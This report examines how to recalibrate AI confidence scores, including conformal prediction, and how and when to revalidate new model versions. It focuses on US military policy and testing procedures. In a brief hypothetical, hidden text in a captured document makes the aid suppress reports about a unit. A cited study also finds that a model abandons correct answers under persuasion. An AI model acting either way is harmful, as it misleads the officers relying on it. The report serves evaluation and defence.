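Fitting a correction can take fewer labels than testing each band of confidence scores separately, because all the labelled answers are used to estimate just one or two numbers. But with a small sample, even a single estimate is uncertain. If 80 of 100 checked answers are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. With 20 of 25 right, the range widens to 61% to 91%, and a correction fitted to those 25 answers could easily make a well-calibrated scale worse.

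### What studies with few labels have found

The number of labels needed for recalibration varies a lot between tasks. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) adapted Jev to published text-classification tasks and found little gain from calibrating with more than about 100 labels, though it measured the gain in classification scores, not calibration error. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) moved emotion classifiers from one collection of texts to another and recalibrated them with 25, 50 or 100 labels. About 50 labels did nearly as well as the full set for one collection, but more labels barely helped for another, so the remaining error there wasn't mainly due to sample size.

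A third collection needed larger samples because some of its emotions were rare, and small random samples often contained no examples of them. When the researchers made sure that each sample had both positive and negative cases, 25 labels came close to the full result. Attack warnings have the same problem. If attacks follow 2% of days, a random sample of 50 days has a 36% chance of containing no attack. Staff can include more attack days, but they then have to correct for the inflated base rate, or the aid's probabilities will be too high.

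Pooling labels across subjects can make recalibration more accurate when labels are scarce. Li and Yang (2026) calculate the gain in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*. Staff fit one isotonic curve to the labels from every kind of question, then adjust it for each kind, using held-out labels to decide how large the adjustments should be. With 300 kinds of question and 16 labels each, fitting each kind alone leaves an excess Brier score of the order of 0.16. The error in the shared curve is only about 0.0035, and if each kind differs from it by a constant shift, estimating that shift adds at most about 0.06. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and assume that the model's confidence figures have the same distribution for every kind of question.

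Practical guides can make recalibration sound easier than this. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, says as few as 50 labelled examples are enough to recover most of a model's calibration. That matches the result for one of the emotion collections but not the others. In Li and Yang's main theorem, the error depends on how many kinds of question there are, how many labels each has and how much the kinds differ, so the theorem gives no single number.

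### Recalibrating from unlabelled questions

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) presents a method that needs no labels from the new subject. It uses about 20 questions to identify the kind of subject they come from and predict how accurate the model will be above each confidence level. Twenty questions about virology, for example, would produce a correction suited to virology.

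The method still needs many labels from elsewhere. Li and colleagues took exam questions with known answers from 57 subjects and built 20,000 artificial mixtures, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology. For each mixture, they calculated the main model's accuracy on answers above each confidence level, then trained a smaller language model to predict those figures from 20 sample questions. The training penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates.

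They then used each method to choose a cut-off above which at least 90% of the answers from Google's PaLM 2 would be right. The new method succeeded on 85% of test mixtures, compared with 64% for a single curve for all subjects and 47% for a curve drawn from the same 20 questions with their correct answers. The new method also reduced the average calibration error from 0.063 to 0.053, while temperature scaling with 20 labelled questions raised it to 0.079. These results are good evidence against recalibrating on 20 labels alone.

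Most of these test mixtures combined subjects that had also appeared in training. In a separate test with entirely new domains, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the new method found a suitable cut-off 74% of the time, compared with 63% for a single curve. A headquarters that relied on it in a new field might therefore get a cut-off that lets through too many errors about one time in four. The method handles only multiple-choice questions, and a model update would require rerunning the whole labelled collection and retraining the smaller model.

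### Choosing the smallest correction that works

Hospitals have faced the same shortage of outcomes for years, and their statisticians have developed ways to avoid correcting too much. Vergouwe and colleagues proposed one in 2017 that compares four options:

- Keep the old model.
- Shift all its predictions up or down.
- Shift and stretch them, as Platt scaling does.
- Refit the whole model on recent patients.

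The procedure first tests whether the refitted model describes the recent patients significantly better than the old one. If it doesn't, the hospital changes nothing. Otherwise, the procedure tries corrections to the old model, starting with the simplest, and stops when the refitted model is no longer significantly better than the corrected one. With few patients, the tests rarely find a significant difference, so the hospital makes a small correction or none.

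A headquarters can't refit a vendor's model, but it could follow the same logic, with isotonic regression as the most flexible option. With only 50 checked answers, it would usually make a simple shift or no change, because 50 answers can't support much more.

Staff also have to decide when to check for drift. If they test each month's new answers separately and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, a stable aid has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year. Davis and colleagues, who followed the kidney-injury models described earlier, published a detector in 2020 that monitors continuously. It adjusts a calibration curve slightly after every outcome and tracks the gap between the model's predictions and the curve. When recent gaps are larger than older ones by more than chance would explain, the detector raises an alarm and discards the older data. The hospital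 can then use the remaining recent patients to correct the model.

The detector can't react before outcomes arrive, though, so it suits a hospital better than an intelligence cell.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers rather than a corrected percentage, and it guarantees how often the list will include the right one.

Suppose an aid identifies vehicles from reports, and staff know the true type for 99 past reports. They note the probability the aid gave to the true type in each case, rank the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest, and take the 90th, which is 30%. From then on, the aid lists every type it gives a probability of at least 30%. If it gives 55% to a tank, 35% to an armoured personnel carrier and 10% to a lorry, the officer sees "tank or armoured personnel carrier".

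If the new report is drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, the probability the aid gives to its true type is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case the list includes the true type. This guarantee holds even if the aid's probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities produce long lists.

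The guarantee is an average over all reports, so the lists could include the true type 95% of the time for tanks but only 60% of the time for a rare launcher. The guarantee fails when the cases change. If reports from a forest are vaguer and the aid gives the true type a probability below 30% in a quarter of them, the lists will include the true type only 75% of the time.

Adaptive versions adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive. In the method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the aid changes the miss rate it aims for after each case:

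next target = current target + 0.05 × (0.10 − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the last list left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The 0.05 sets the speed of adjustment, and users can choose another value. If the target starts at 10%, one miss cuts it to 5.5%, which makes the next list longer. A success raises the target by half a percentage point, so nine successes cancel one miss. Over time, the share of misses settles at 10%, however the cases change.

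That is still only an average over time. A dangerous week with many misses can be followed by quiet weeks of very long lists, and the average will still look fine. The method also needs feedback on whether each list was right before it can adjust. If that feedback takes two months, the threshold is always two months out of date. Most of the officer's answers are also free text, so the aid would first need a list of candidate answers to choose from.

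### Checked answers that mislead

Flaws in the outcome data that staff collect affect every recalibration method that uses it. Suppose an aid displays 90% confidence for 200 answers, and 180 of them are right. Staff check only the 40 that look odd to them, and 28 of those are right. Recalibrating on these 40 would lower the displayed confidence from 90% to 70%, although 90% was correct for the full set.

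To avoid this, staff also need to check a random sample of the answers they would normally pass. If they check one in four of the other 160 and find 38 of 40 right, each of those 40 counts as four answers, so the estimate is (28 + 4 × 38) ÷ 200 = 90%. The officer using the 90% rule would therefore have to read some high-confidence answers that seem not to need it.

Delay can bias the record too. Staff learn that an answer about a bridge was wrong when a convoy has to turn back, but they may have no record that a correct answer was right. If they fit a correction to only the answers resolved so far, errors will be overrepresented. It is safer to wait until nearly all the answers from a given period have resolved, then fit the correction to that whole period. This correction is less biased but relies on older data, so it suits slow drift better than a sudden change.

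### Exercises and real conversations

Military exercises supply many outcomes quickly because the organisers know the truth. But if they write attacks into half the days of a scenario, a correction fitted to the exercise will build in a 50% base rate and overstate the risk in a quiet sector. Staff could adjust for that if they knew the real rate of attacks, but they would find it harder to adjust for reports that arrive sooner than real ones or for an enemy who follows a script.

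People may also use the aid differently in an exercise than in real work. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, three sets of general-knowledge and science questions, then tried to persuade it to change its answers. By its second reply, calibration error had risen by 20, 14 and 10 percentage points on the three sets. The model often gave up right answers, sometimes with more confidence than before.

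An officer who doubts an answer will often dispute it, even though most don't set out to mislead their aid. A correction fitted to single questions may not hold for the reply that follows, though larger current models may resist such pressure better. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training a small additional network to estimate confidence at each turn, but the network needs access to the model's internal activity, so customers can use it only with open-weight models.

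### Using an old correction on a new version

A correction applies to only one version of the whole system, including its prompt and its source of confidence. In the test described earlier, where models matched handwritten answers to their writers, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on average and was right 25% of the time. A correction that shifts the odds of its stated confidence to match its accuracy would turn 86% into 25%. The same correction would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence from 64% to about 9%, although that model was right 63% of the time.

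An error in that direction wastes the officer's time, but the opposite error is more dangerous. If the old version was underconfident, staff may have fitted a correction that raises its 80% answers to 90%. If the next version is well calibrated, that correction will move answers that are right only 80% of the time into the group the officer passes unread, and 20% of them will be wrong instead of the expected 10%.

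Staff should record the model version, the prompt and the raw confidence, as well as the corrected figure displayed. When a new version arrives, they can switch the correction off and fit a new one. If they have stored only the corrected figures, and isotonic regression has merged several raw values into one, they can't recover the raw values.

### Confidence that carries no information

Recalibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the raw confidence doesn't differ between them. In the handwriting test, the best possible correction for GPT-5.6 Sol would give nearly every answer a confidence of about 63%, which would make the model like Aid A.

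A milder form of the same problem occurs when confidence scores only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones. On hate speech, Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence cut-off that accepted about 80% of Jev's answers, and 42% of those were wrong. Relabelling the accepted answers as 58% likely to be right would make the displayed confidence match their accuracy, but it would not remove any of the errors.

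A headquarters in this position needs either another source of confidence, such as agreement between repeated answers, or a different model. Its labels may be more useful for training a new model than for recalibration. Iqbal and colleagues found that a small classifier overtook Jev on hate speech with between 100 and 250 labelled examples. But the same type of classifier was not clearly better at sorting requests to a digital assistant into 150 kinds, even with 14,939 examples. *MedJev* (2026) found similar variation in hospital data. A conventional model needed about 100 labels to match the ready-made model at ranking emergency patients by their chance of admission, and about 1,000 for readmission within 30 days. For deaths in hospital, it needed more labels than the study had.

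## Should every new version be revalidated before staff rely on it?

Revalidation means testing the whole aid again, on cases like those it will be used on, before anyone relies on it. How urgent this is depends on how staff use the aid. Wrong confidence figures do little harm when an officer reads every answer from a new version, but an officer who passes answers marked 90% without reading them is relying on figures nobody has checked. Every new version should therefore get some testing before staff use its confidence figures to decide which answers to leave unread, though they can often start using the aid sooner. This distinction matters for the US military, which wants new models within a month of their release.

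### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department's chief AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployed "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for what is still legally the Department of Defense.

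Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting rules and the authorisations to operate that software needs before it can run on a military network. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfect models.

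The strategy still includes testing but relies heavily on feedback after release. Units try the models in the field, report back within days and get updates quickly. This can work where errors show up fast, as when a finance office rejects a badly completed travel form, but it works poorly for intelligence assessments, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

The strategy also bases future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Usage is a poor guide to reliability. In Wang and Yin's experiments, described earlier, people followed an updated model about as often whether they liked it more or less. Usage can also rise because staff are ordered to use AI. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says staff are not allowed to bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least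 once.

### Changing vendors during a conflict

The department has already made a much bigger change than a routine update. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours through Maven, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir.

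Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The department refused, declared the company a supply-chain risk and began removing its models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters including Vincent that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September 2026. Maven had switched months earlier.

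Maven's analysts faced a change of vendor, which can change the meaning of a confidence figure more than an update within one model line. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Neither preference nor speed is evidence that the new models' answers are more reliable. No public comparison of Maven's accuracy or calibration before and after the switch appears to exist.

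### What the public record shows about testing

The department offers commercial models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors through its GenAI.mil portal. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The department expects staff to use its version of ChatGPT for unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, which includes work much like the officer's.

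Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the launch of ChatGPT followed "months of security testing". Officials announced that both new models had been approved at Impact Level 5, which allows a cloud system to hold sensitive unclassified data. This approval concerns how well the system protects information, so a model could meet the standard and still be wrong in a third of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence.

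The department doesn't appear to have published any of the following:

- accuracy or calibration results for these models on military questions
- a rule for repeating such tests when a vendor releases a new version
- the confidence figures, if any, that users see

Officials may have tested calibration and kept the results internal or classified. Without published results, though, a headquarters outside the testing teams probably can't look up how far to trust a figure of 90%.

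Some of the department's existing rules would support a calibration test. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, cites the department's 2024 manual for testing AI-enabled systems, which calls for government test data that are independent of the contractor's training data. The manual also requires programme managers to have a way to detect and respond to changes in performance after fielding. But each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, and its testers don't have to accept another service's results. If the Air Force validated a maintenance aid for aircraft engines, the Navy could still repeat the whole validation before using it on ships' turbines.

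Staffing is also short. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The GAO also found that staff cuts had reduced the capacity of the department's operational test office, which had 173 weapon programmes to oversee in 2025.

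### What Congress and the White House require

Congress has asked for common tests, but on a much slower timetable than Hegseth's. The defence authorisation act for 2026 became law in December 2025, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces the main provision. A team drawn from across the defence department must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures and "time periods for validating" models. The department must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year and is tied to an information system whose failure would do serious harm.

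The phrase about time periods could lead to regular revalidation, but the section doesn't require a new test when a model changes. If the framework called for validation once a year and the department met its 30-day target, staff could rely on several untested versions between validations. The same act calls for risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies, according to Lawfare.

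The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, deals more directly with silent changes. National security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also requires testing and validation, and gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. It tells agencies to provide the most advanced models "without delay", but the 30-day target that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it comes from Hegseth's strategy.

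A vendor that followed the approval rule would have to announce changes it might otherwise have made silently. But the memorandum doesn't define a material modification. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, a compiler bug and a routing fault made answers worse even though there was no new model. An engineer might reasonably have thought that either underlying change was too small to report. Officials can also approve a change without testing it. Neither the memorandum nor section 1533 mentions calibration, so an agency could comply with both by measuring only accuracy.

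Two proposals would go further. The first is a May 2026 House subcommittee draft for next year's defence act, set out in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would write the 30-day goal into law, but pair it with a registry of each model's version history and performance. For aids that influence decisions about the use of force, its summary calls for "rapid revalidation", and its text calls for procedures to field the aids quickly after material changes to the software, model, data or operational context. This list covers both causes of drift, since a new operational context changes the cases an aid is used on.

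The other is a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate. Under a 30-day deployment target, a model could be deployed and withdrawn between two certifications. Both proposals could change a great deal before becoming law, or never become law.

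### Why test every version?

The best argument for testing every version is that no easier check predicts the result. Calibration can improve on one test and worsen on another, as it did across the Claude Sonnet versions. If a headquarters had validated Sonnet 4 on its own questions and then read that Sonnet 4.6 was better calibrated on a public benchmark, it still wouldn't have known how often the new version's answers to those questions would be right when it gave them 90% confidence.

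Officers are also unlikely to detect a change in calibration through everyday use before the next version arrives, because outcomes take time to emerge and the errors that matter most are in answers they don't read.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, its operators learn not to trust it and work around it in the field. The betting game described earlier supports the claim about trust, since players stayed wary after the AI had become reliable again. People who want fast adoption therefore have a reason to support testing, because skipping a month of it could lose them more than a month of use.

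### Why not test every version?

Most updates probably help, as the ConfidenceBench results for Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro suggest. A headquarters that keeps an old version while it tests a better one accepts avoidable errors, and if it delayed every update this way, it would always be using an outdated model.

This is a good argument against long tests but a much weaker one against short tests, because a stored set of questions with known answers gives results in days. Testing also doesn't have to delay use, since staff can start using the new version as soon as it clears security, as long as they read its answers. Courtney puts the usual time for a security authorisation to operate at three to six months or more, so a two-week calibration test could easily fit within that period. It would still fit if officials got authorisation down to 30 days.

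Security fixes are harder to fit into a testing schedule. Suppose someone finds that hidden text in a captured document can make the aid suppress reports about a particular unit. Two weeks with that flaw would be worse than uncertain confidence figures, so the headquarters should install the fix at once. But a fix to a filter or a system prompt can change calibration, so staff should stop using the confidence figures to decide which answers to skip until they have repeated at least a short test.

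Testing might also make an organisation more dependent on a single vendor. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, because a vendor may fall behind its rivals. On 1 May the department increased the number of approved vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each vendor released a new model every quarter, testers would have to do 32 evaluations a year, and an overworked office might respond by approving fewer vendors.

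An organisation can use the same test questions for every model, so that adding one takes little more than the time to run it and check its answers. Testing a second vendor's model in advance also helps in an emergency, because the organisation already knows how that model behaves on its work and can switch without guessing what the new figures mean.

A harder objection to answer is that passing a test could make staff complacent. The stored questions describe past work, and next month's cases may differ. The system may also change after the test. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a certificate is useful only while someone can show that the system in use is the one that passed. Otherwise auditors have to repeat the test on a schedule or treat the system as uncertified. Skipping the test wouldn't solve either problem, but both are strong reasons to treat each result as temporary and to keep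 checking a random sample of unread answers.

### Rules for medical devices and rules in Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical software, and lets manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

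- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, if it follows the protocol. If an updated version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer shouldn't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

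A headquarters could borrow this idea by agreeing on the tests and pass marks once, then applying them to every version without a new debate. That would address much of the complaint about delay. However, a device manufacturer controls its own model and can describe a planned change precisely, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. A military customer often learns what a vendor has changed only from a release note, if at all. The customer's plan would therefore have to focus more on how the new version performs than on how the vendor built it.

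The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The act also requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, but it has no separate requirement for calibration.

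Under the EU AI Act, a new model version inside a high-risk aid may or may not require a new assessment, depending on what the provider planned and what the change does. A hospital in Europe may therefore have legal grounds to demand one. The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a military headquarters has to write that demand into its contract.

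British and NATO guidance supports repeated testing in principle. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, treats assurance as work that continues throughout a system's life. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for testing within well-defined uses across the life cycle. A headquarters could cite either to support revalidation, but would still have to choose its own calibration tests and pass marks.

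### How much testing, and when

Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, proposes matching the test to the risk. Chatbots, document summarisers and other low-risk office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. Aids for intelligence analysis, logistics and maintenance would get a 15-day review that builds on tests by other services. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. Courtney gives no cost estimates and expects the services to resist giving up their own testing authority.

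Sorting aids by type could put some of them in the wrong tier. A document summariser sounds harmless, but if an officer puts its summaries into a briefing unread, a security scan and a standard benchmark won't show how many errors come with them. It would be safer to sort by what people do with the answers and by what has changed:

| Tier | When it applies | What to do before relying on the confidence figures |
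|---|---|---|
| Light | Someone reads every answer, or only the serving software has changed | Rerun about 100 stored questions and compare the results with the last run |
| Standard | Staff pass some answers unread, and the weights, prompt, retrieval, filters or source of confidence have changed | Follow all the steps below |
| Full | Answers feed into targeting, attack warnings or other decisions where one error can cost lives | Follow all the steps below, with independent testers, deliberately deceptive cases and a longer trial on live reports |

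If a light check finds a clear shift, the aid moves up a tier. The standard procedure has eight steps.

1. **Record the full configuration.** Staff note the model's name and date, system prompt, document collection, filters, reasoning effort, serving software and hardware, as far as the vendor will disclose them, along with the source of the confidence figures and any correction applied to them. Courtney proposes a similar inventory to travel with each model, covering its training history, components, software and security tests. That list omits the system prompt and the reasoning setting, either of which can change calibration.

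2. **Run the new version alongside the old.** For a week or two both versions answer the same live questions, but staff see only the old one's answers. Testers save both sets with the raw confidence figures. Few outcomes will be known by then, but testers can already see whether the new version marks many more answers 90%, and can look into the cases where the two disagree.

3. **Test both versions on unpublished local cases.** Each subject needs its own questions, with enough hard ones to show what happens when the aid is out of its depth. If four subjects have 200 questions each, two versions produce 1,600 answers. At a minute each, checking them takes about 27 hours. Writing the questions takes far longer, but staff can reuse most of them. They should replace some each time, because events change the answers and a vendor that sees the questions might train on them.

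4. **Recalibrate.** Testers fit a correction on half of the new version's answers and measure it on the other half. If they measured it on the answers used to fit it, the result would look too good.

5. **Apply pass marks set in advance.** The most important one limits errors among answers above the officer's cut-off. Testers should also set a limit for each subject, and one for new errors on questions that the old version got right.

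6. **Brief the users.** A one-page note lists the kinds of question on which the new version does worse, with examples, and explains whether its raw figures are too high or too low.

7. **Keep a way back.** The headquarters keeps the old version available, with its own prompt and its own correction, because the old model with the new correction would be a third, untested system. A named officer has the authority to switch back, and knows in advance what would justify it.

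8. **Keep checking.** Staff read a random sample of the answers they would normally pass, and repeat the test if the questions, the sources or the system change.

The pass mark has to be chosen carefully because luck affects every test. Suppose the second half of the test includes 200 answers at or above the 90% cut-off, and the new version passes if no more than 28 are wrong. A version whose true accuracy on such answers is 90% would fail about 3% of the time. A version with 80% accuracy would pass about 2% of the time, but one with 85% accuracy would pass about 40% of the time. A headquarters that couldn't tolerate 85% would need either a stricter mark, which would reject more good versions, or more questions, which would take more work.

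For a standard aid, the procedure could fit within 30 days if the questions already exist. This schedule is an estimate, because nobody appears to have tried a procedure like this from start to finish in a headquarters. There is better evidence for the individual steps. Tests of successive versions support checking each subject separately, and Marvin's players did well or badly depending on whether they knew where the new errors were. OpenAI's return to the previous GPT-4o in April 2025 shows the value of being able to restore an earlier version.

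### What the screen should show in the meantime

Until the test is finished, the aid could hide its confidence figures, show them with a warning, or show a score labelled with its version and date. The best option depends on how many answers the officer has time to read.

Take the old and new versions from the earlier example, in which the new version was more accurate but overconfident. The officer has 200 answers to clear and normally has time to read 80 of them. If reading an answer always reveals an error, the choices compare like this:

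| Version and working rule | Answers read | Errors passed unread |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, reading everything below 90% | 80 | 12 |
| New version, same rule | 20 | 24 |
| New version, figures hidden, 80 read at random | 80 | 18 |
| New version, reading the 80 with the lowest figures | 80 | 16 |
| New version, figures hidden, everything read | 200 | 0 |

Using the old rule with the new version gives the worst result. Hiding the figures helps, because the officer goes back to reading 80 answers, but it also hides some information about which answers are doubtful. An officer who has time to read only 80 would do better to keep the old version until the test is finished, even though the new one is more accurate. An officer who reads none of the answers should switch at once, since the old version would let 40 errors through and the new one 30.

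Hiding the figures is the safest choice if staff can read every answer, because it stops them from applying a cut-off they learned on another version. Doing that would have hurt results in the colour-guessing experiment. If staff can't read every answer, they will need another way to choose which ones to read, and may rely on their memory of what the old version got wrong. Choosing at random is better, and staff should also read every answer on the most serious subjects.

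A general warning, such as "confidence not yet tested for this version", is easy to add but probably does little by itself. Many of Solomon and colleagues' participants chose the worse policy despite a similar warning, and the 2024 experiments on miscalibrated confidence showed that such warnings can also lower trust in an underconfident AI. A warning should therefore come with an instruction, such as "read every answer about enemy positions".

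A dated score is the most informative choice, but only once the new version has some test results. The screen might read: "Version of 14 August, logistics: 45 of 50 checked answers marked 90% were right." With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be between 79% and 96%, so the screen should show that range too. It should never show the old version's score beside the new version's answers, even with a date, because a busy officer will probably read the percentage and miss the date. If a question falls outside the subjects tested, the aid should show no score.

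None of the experiments compared these displays after a real model update, so the choice between them relies on indirect evidence and arithmetic. A headquarters could collect better evidence during its next update with little extra work. It could give different displays to different teams, mix questions with known answers into their work, and count the errors each team fails to catch.
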